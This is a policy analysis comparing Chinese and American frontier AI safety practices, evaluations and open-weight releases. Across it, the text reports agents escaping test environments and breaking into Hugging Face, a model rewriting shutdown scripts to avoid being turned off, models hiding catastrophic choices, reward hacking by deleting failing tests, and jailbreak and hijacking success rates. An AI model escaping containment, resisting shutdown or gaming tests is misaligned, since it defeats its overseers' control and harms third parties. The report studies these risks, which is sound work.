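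However, the first standards China finished were about labelling AI-generated content. TC260 left long-term risks out of the chatbot standard in the same year that it strengthened the framework's warnings about weapons. If the movement is real, it has gone furthest where catastrophic risk is least related to content control. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect content to remain the priority, and judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

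Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in DigiChina that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what developers may release. Four months later, the CAC was still accepting filings under the 2023 measures. But in May the CAC and two other agencies had issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India. Tse says it would be the first of its kind. If the final standard requires developers to prove that they can stop an agent, it will turn one of Chinese officials' warnings about loss of control into a legal duty.

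## What do developers in each country do about dangerous capabilities?

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test whether their models could help someone spread a virus or break into a bank. Companies that run such tests do so because they promised to, expect a rule, or are worried. American developers were in much the same position until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of their safety practices also began as promises.

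### The Chinese pledges

Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By early 2025 three Chinese companies had signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. AI Frontiers found later that year that none of them had fulfilled the commitments.

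On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu, signed a safety pledge. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), protect their data and infrastructure, accept more outside oversight, and research the safety of AI agents and robots. Concordia AI notes that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. A Chinese signatory could therefore run all the promised tests without having decided what result would stop a release.

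CAICT, the state-affiliated institute behind the pledge, followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Many voluntary pledges get less follow-up than this. But the companies were to report to CAICT, not the public, so a company that ignored the request risked little embarrassment.

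According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 at a session of the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned of CBRN misuse. The new text calls for signatories to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies signed for the first time. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known developer, did not sign the new version, for unclear reasons.

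### The Shanghai framework, step by step

The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets the thresholds that the pledge lacks. They meant it as an example for other developers. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works.

Before training a new model, a developer predicts what it will be able to do. The developer can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Before release, the developer tests the model in several risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and compares the results with two thresholds for each risk. The "yellow line" is an early warning, and the "red line" marks an unacceptable risk.

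If the model is well below the yellow line, the developer can continue work with ordinary monitoring. As the model approaches the yellow line, the developer must add protections and oversight before going further. If it crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release because users may find abilities that the tests missed.

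For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as interpreting laboratory procedures. A score of 80% on the multiple-choice questions would show that a model has a lot of relevant knowledge, as a good graduate student does, but not whether it could help a novice grow a virus he could not have grown alone. Someone still has to decide which score crosses the red line. American safety policies have the same weakness.

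The framework changed Chinese practice. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on CBRN misuse or on models that deceive their developers. The assessment that impressed Clark was based on this framework and used some software from Britain's AI safety institute. But the laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek adopt its thresholds, so its red lines only prevent a release if the developer has accepted them.

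### What the leading Chinese companies do

The largest Chinese companies describe their safety work in terms too general to show whether they test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make nerve gas. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it assesses and red-teams its models throughout development and includes safety data in their training. It advises users of AI agents to limit the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a person approve important operations. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations.

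DeepSeek apparently tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but did not publish the results, according to a report cited by Zhang and colleagues.

Chinese developers have written more openly about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task instead of doing it. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a 2016 OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game. The model scored more points than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, and it never finished the race. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

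In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on rewarding coding agents reliably and called reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect goal. DeepSeek has also worked on reducing reward hacking in agents, a subject that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October. This research could help prevent loss of control. It also has a commercial purpose, because customers want coding agents that fix bugs instead of deleting the tests that fail.

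ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has made the most explicit staffing commitment. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to that of its model-building teams and wants academic and other institutions to validate its work independently, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

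ByteDance had reportedly created another department, for AI data and safety, by August. It grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Despite its name, the department seems to have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report in the state-backed newspaper The Paper that Seed will be the first frontier laboratory in China with a dedicated safety and alignment department. If that is right, it reflects badly on the other companies. All 17 signatories promised dedicated safety teams in December 2024, but nearly two years passed before one of them created a department for the risks of advanced models. Perhaps the others had teams for content or cybersecurity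 and considered the promise kept.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, changed the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less dangerous. When it introduced the model on 24 October 2026, it announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general programming tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company planned to release the model's weights in November, and said it did not want such a release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot cannot monitor what they do or update the safeguards, so it had to reduce the ability beforehand.

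On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the measures to reduce this ability scored 90.5%. The reduction is modest, and the new model still outperformed its predecessor. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures at the time of the announcement. Even with K3.1 Pro's weights, researchers would need the unreleased version to verify the comparison. Still, Moonshot measured a dangerous ability, reduced it despite some loss of performance, and published the result, as one would hope a cautious developer would.

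Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

### What silence proves

Chinese companies publish far less about their safety tests than the leading American ones, so their publications are not a reliable guide to what they test. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tested for self-replication but did not mention it in its publications.

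The state also limits what companies can disclose. Z.ai used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, and claimed that all of them were already public. According to Colville, the list later disappeared from its website, and Z.ai now says future findings will go through state databases. Since 2025 companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but no rule requires them to tell the public. A Chinese developer could therefore have had an accident as bad as OpenAI's, and dealt with it properly, without anyone abroad knowing.

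Chinese laboratories disclose some problems in their technical papers. Colville found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and, in some cases, crashed the company's own systems. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging anyone else's systems. This may not have happened, or the companies may have left it out.

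A frontier safety policy is a public commitment, so a company that has not published one has not made that commitment, whatever its engineers do privately. Similarly, employees cannot rely on a whistleblower policy they have never heard of, and according to Colville, many Chinese laboratories lack one.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the people Graylin and colleagues spoke to indicated that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. These conversations are better evidence of neglect than the lack of a published test report, but they were not a survey, and ByteDance announced its new team three months later.

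### Safety research in the two countries

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to May 2024, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. They included work on making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing whether models seek power. Tse's claim that output more than doubled in a year dates from 2025.

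These figures cover only China, so they cannot show whether Americans publish more. A fair comparison would need the same definition of frontier safety for both countries and a rule for counting joint work. For example, one paper that Concordia AI highlighted in early 2025 studied how models refuse harmful requests and had authors from Hong Kong, Harbin and Microsoft. A count of papers would also leave out much American work, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their test results in long reports that accompany new models. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that Chinese work on alignment, safeguards and evaluation was much less developed than American and British work.

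Chinese research covers similar subjects to American research. In one paper selected by Concordia AI, researchers including a vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to conceal them, and models with stronger reasoning were often riskier. In another of the selected papers, researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai trained a model to distinguish legitimate questions about chemical synthesis from harmful ones. Later in 2025, Chinese researchers published work on safer protein-design models and on measuring self-replication in agents, according to AI Safety in China.

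Researchers at Alibaba tried having two strong models debate each other to help a weaker model supervise them. Debate and supervision by a weaker model both come from earlier research at OpenAI. Chinese scientists are evidently reading the American literature and taking the problems it raises seriously.

But they mostly work at universities and state-backed institutes. Only one of the seven technical papers in that selection came from a leading Chinese developer, Alibaba. Seven papers chosen by a newsletter are a tiny sample, but where researchers work matters because a professor at Tsinghua cannot delay the release of a DeepSeek model. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable models also employ many of the people who study how those models might go wrong.

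### American policies, accidents and pauses

The large American developers have published frontier safety policies, which California law now requires them to follow. Under its policy, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A Chinese company with no published thresholds could have taken the same precaution, but outsiders would have had no public commitment to hold it to.

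American companies can also change their promises. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still publishes reports on the risks of its models. But a developer that will pause only while it is comfortably ahead is reasoning much as critics expect China to. Many people in Washington would have cited the same change by DeepSeek as proof that China disregards AI risk.

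The American record on accidents is worse than the published policies suggest. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped environments meant for testing their hacking skills and attacked real targets, as did models being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute. Critics want companies to run such tests for dangerous capabilities, but these tests caused damage.

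Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, one the British institute had developed. The research firm Frontier Security reported the escape, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The problem is therefore common to the technology and current testing methods, and neither country has solved it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When more OpenAI agents got past their restrictions in September, the company paused most work with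 its most capable models. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions cost money, so they are strong evidence that the companies take some risks seriously. The nearest Chinese equivalents are Moonshot's removal of hacking material and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. However, the American companies paused only after systems had gone out of control, and a pause after a break-in is little evidence that the safeguards meant to prevent it were adequate.

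The American companies also deserve some credit for telling the public, which no comprehensive federal rule required them to do. But they were under some pressure to disclose, because a victim whose network their models had broken into might reveal the attack anyway. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

### Why do Chinese developers do less?

The American companies have more detailed public policies, more in-house safety researchers, and a record of costly pauses. This gap has several possible explanations other than Chinese developers being indifferent to danger.

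One explanation is that Chinese companies treat safety as a matter of compliance. Graylin and colleagues report that developers there generally follow the government's rules, already find them burdensome, and do not regard safety as a research priority in its own right. A company that does only what the filing standard requires will not learn whether its model can help someone misuse a pathogen. This explanation fits most of the evidence, and it implies that Chinese practice could change quickly if the CAC added a test for dangerous capabilities.

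Moonshot's filtering of its training data makes K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful to criminals, but even this restraint may have been partly an attempt to comply with expected rules. About a week before the company announced the model, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot must have begun filtering before the draft appeared, but newspapers had reported since July that officials were considering controls on advanced models. A company that planned to publish its weights worldwide had good reason to prepare for them.

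Lack of money is another explanation, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* considers it more important than ideology. China has plenty of private wealth, with 539 billionaires worth a total of $2.2 trillion, according to estimates the article cites. But Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the government wants them to provide services such as schooling and poverty relief, not set political agendas. Independent safety groups therefore have almost no funding. A graduate in Beijing who worries about AI can find a poorly funded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs, while one in San Francisco can have a well-paid career in AI safety.

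This explains why China has few independent groups that test models and criticise developers. It explains much less about the behaviour of Alibaba or ByteDance, which can afford to hire ten safety researchers without philanthropic funding.

A company well behind the frontier may also reasonably believe that its models are not dangerous yet. Someone planning a cyberattack would use a stronger model if they could get one, so developers at the frontier have a greater duty to test. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability depends on this reasoning.

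The excuse is getting weaker as Chinese models improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model scored 65.7% on a test of practical programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Those are the company's own figures, and the test measures programming rather than hacking. But CAISI, the US government's evaluator, found that the earlier Kimi K3 was better at exploiting vulnerabilities than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this respect. A criminal who wants to run a model privately, where no company can monitor or block him, is limited to open-weight models, and Moonshot already made the best of these for exploiting vulnerabilities.

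Chinese developers often blame American chip restrictions. Several told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Chinese laboratories do lack computing power. Practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and adapting models to them takes engineers' time. Some safety tests are also expensive. A multiple-choice biology test costs very little, but running an agent on a simulated network for many hours, hundreds of times, uses computing power that the company could sell to customers.

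Supporters of the restrictions reply that the gap is intended and gains time. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only maximum pressure through export controls, combined with narrow talks, can change that. On this view, more chips would mainly give China more powerful models and less reason to compromise.

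The developers' argument would be more convincing if they had promised to spend extra computing power on safety. Moonshot used substantially more computing power in the later stages of training K3.1 Pro than it had for K3, and its launch post presents the result as better performance in every domain. A laboratory under competitive pressure will probably use most of any additional chips to improve performance too. ByteDance's promise to its new team is an exception, made while the restrictions were still in force.

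McGuire's argument also has a gap. Restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they don't give those developers a reason to test whether a model could help someone make bioweapons, and a company hurrying to catch up may skip the test. The restrictions could make Chinese models both weaker and less carefully tested, and whether that is safer on balance depends on how far behind the models stay. A shortage of chips can explain only the omission of measures that need a lot of computing power, and publishing a safety policy, setting a threshold in advance and protecting whistleblowers need almost none.

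## What do tests of Chinese and American models show?

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. It gave no figure for American companies. Most of the 857 must be small models and variants, for which an American company might not write a safety report either.

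However, many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them without waiting for the companies. Both American and Chinese evaluators have done so.

### What a model can do and what it refuses

Dangerous capabilities, such as writing code that breaks into a web browser, are different from safeguards, which stop people from using those capabilities. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add separate filters that check what users type and what the model answers.

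Evaluators measure a model's capability by giving it hard tasks, preferably with the filters off. To measure its safeguards, they make harmful requests and count how often it complies. They then repeat the requests using "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around its refusals.

Suppose one model always agrees to write an attack on a modern browser but cannot produce one that works. Another can write a working attack in an hour but refuses 99 requests out of 100. The first model does worse on a safeguard test, but the second is more dangerous because a criminal who keeps asking will eventually get a working attack. This would no longer be true if the first model became capable enough to write one, because it never refuses.

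### How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined so far, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance,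 GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek did not report, and two of them used questions that were not public. Developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

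In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found another Chinese model to be closer to the frontier. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

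| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning a known browser flaw into an attack) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
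| OTIS-AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on exam questions but fall well behind on long practical tasks. Breaking into a network is a long practical task, so headlines about China catching up on a science or mathematics test are a poor guide to the danger of its models being used for hacking.

A Chinese evaluator also found a gap. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (26 November 2026) compared a newer version of DeepSeek's model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it could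 not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might help people who lack the knowledge with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

A model that lags the frontier by several months can still be dangerous. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones, which typically require ten years of experience, in 2025. At that pace, a model four to eight months behind the frontier can still do things that no model could do a year or two earlier.

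### How well do the safeguards hold?

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, produced the figures that American critics quote most. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to GovConExec, the DeepSeek models responded to 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%, so the exact figures depend on the counting method, but the gap is large in both reports.

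CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make it do something its user never wanted. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as the American ones, and in the simulations they often sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. Some attacks tailored to the model worked, but it withstood more such attacks than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American models.

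But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a software attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Z.ai had evidently trained it to recognise requests that sound criminal, but a competent attacker would leave out the wording that makes them sound that way.

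Concordia AI found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's August version. Its safety had improved substantially since April, but when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra filters recovered 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology.

The loss-of-control results are harder to interpret. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without the filters and in 12% with them. However, it often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested, especially in this kind of scenario, and Concordia AI advises caution about the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or play along with what looks like a story about a rebellious machine.

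SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI has since published such results for a DeepSeek model, but more than three months after the date in the model's name. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and gave up any right to revise or veto it, which is better evidence of concern about these risks than another pledge would be.

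### One number for risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor combines a model's capability and safety scores into separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Greater capability raises an index, and better safeguards lower it.

A simple calculation with CAISI's figures shows how capability and safeguards interact, though it is not one of Concordia AI's own scores. It multiplies each model's score on the browser-attack test by the share of such work its safeguards let through. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and refused nothing, so its risk score is 21.4. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 with its outer filters off. If the public version let through a quarter of this work, its risk score would be about 9.5, and the weaker Chinese model would be the greater risk. Opus would be the greater risk if it let through more than 56%, and with no working safeguards its risk score would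 be nearly 1.8 times that of GLM-5.2.

Multiplying a model's ability by its willingness wrongly assumes that half the ability means half the danger. Some attacks need a minimum level of skill, and a model below that level contributes nothing, however willing it is. Because DeepSeek cannot complete an attack on a live target, its refusals are almost irrelevant to that particular danger. A single index is therefore more useful for following trends than for deciding whether a given model is safe to release.

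An early report from the monitor, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest risk index recorded had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. It also found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

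In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests or scoring may explain part of the increase.

### China's tests of its own models

CAICT found serious weaknesses in Chinese models two months before CAISI published its results on DeepSeek. In July 2025, CAICT released ratings for 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

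The full results followed in November. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

CAISI's findings are hard to dismiss as American propaganda because CAICT, a body under China's industry ministry, had measured the same kind of weakness and published its results. But CAICT tested no American models, so its results cannot show whether Chinese models are worse.

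ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results. For example, CAICT did not name a Chinese reasoning model that produced harmful content three times as often under attack. A customer choosing a coding model therefore cannot use the ratings to avoid the worst one. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Certificates give companies a reason to improve, but a company with a bad model can choose not to register.

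### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies' practices instead of testing their models. Its scale runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek got an F, as did America's xAI and France's Mistral, but Alibaba did not.

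Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. All three companies that got an F were among these four, which may partly reflect how much the index rewards disclosure. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, so its standards are stricter than most governments'. Those standards affect every company's grade, so they do not explain why DeepSeek ranks below Anthropic.

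### The national-security reading

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for CNAS, draws the most alarming conclusions from evidence of this kind. It assesses models from seven Chinese developers and concludes that the models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It divides the dangers into military (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), political (such as censorship and espionage) and economic (dependence on Chinese technology). According to the report, these dangers reach America either because the Chinese state uses the models itself or because the models spread around the world.

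Remler's main recommendation about method is to measure risk in absolute terms. If a Chinese model can run a cyberattack on its own, it threatens the United States even if an American model is better. He is right, and talk of who is winning the race tends to obscure this. He also complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late, and wants future ones published within 72 hours of a model's release.

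One of Remler's most striking figures, that DeepSeek's agents are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, comes from the September 2025 evaluation. But a month after his report, CAISI found that no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2.

Many of the dangers he describes also have little to do with safeguards. The Chinese army would not need to jailbreak a model it ran on its own computers. The army's use of AI may be a good reason for Americans to worry about China, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers ignore the risk of accidents or criminal misuse.

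### Are the comparisons fair?

The most important problem is that evaluators often compare different kinds of product. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the public versions of the American models, with their filters on. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have produced different results, and Concordia AI's results with and without filters show how large the difference can be. The comparison is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of how well it protects its ordinary customers, but fairer as a measure of what criminals can get, because they can download the model too. They can also remove its trained refusals, which CAISI did not try, so these results may understate the danger.

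The models' ages also affect the comparison. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about seven months later. DeepSeek has since replaced the models behind the 2025 figures, so those figures are out of date as a description of Chinese AI.

The language of a test could also affect its results. Chinese companies prepare their models for the filing tests, so the models may refuse harmful requests more reliably in Chinese than in English. CAISI does not state which language it used to test GLM-5.2. A good test would give each model the same harmful requests in both languages.

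Every evaluator also has interests. CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China. Concordia AI argues for cooperation with the West and accepted a fee from DeepSeek, though they agreed on the fee in advance and it did not depend on the findings. Results that go against an evaluator's interests are especially valuable. CAISI reported that a Chinese model resisted hijacking attempts, and Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek's model sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown.

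Political speech can distort a model's safety score in either direction, because an American evaluator may mark it down for following the Chinese Communist Party line and a Chinese one for departing from it. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated party narratives four times as often as American models did. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of "content security risk". Both tests measure something real, but their results don't belong in a comparison of catastrophic risk.

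### Differences between countries and between companies

The evidence for a capability gap holds despite these objections, because CAISI and Concordia AI have different interests and used different tests, yet both place DeepSeek behind the best American models. The size of the gap is less certain, since it varies with the model and the task.

The best-protected American models also resist attack better than the Chinese models tested so far. The American security company Gray Swan reached a similar result with newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, with questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers in the tracker's hijacking test got control of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

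However, the worst result in that test, 94.3%, came from an open-weight model made by the American company Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries partly means comparing open-weight models with closed ones. That cannot explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was in the American group that did much better than DeepSeek in 2025.

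Results also differ greatly among American companies. In Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading American models for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to comply with most harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but hundreds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore do little to stop someone who can get the same help from xAI or DeepSeek.

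## Does releasing powerful models openly show disregard for risk?

A company that runs a chatbot may notice that a criminal is misusing it and close his account. The company can't do this if he downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself. Chinese developers release most of their best models this way, while the leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers. Many critics consider this the strongest evidence that China disregards AI risk, because companies are actually doing it and can't take back a model once they release it.

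### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, block users, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a government letter. A company cannot do that once thousands of people have copied a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, therefore recommends releasing models in tiers, with full openness only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be reduced.

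Users can also remove the safeguards. The developer's outer filters run on its own servers, so they don't come with the weights. The trained refusals do, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

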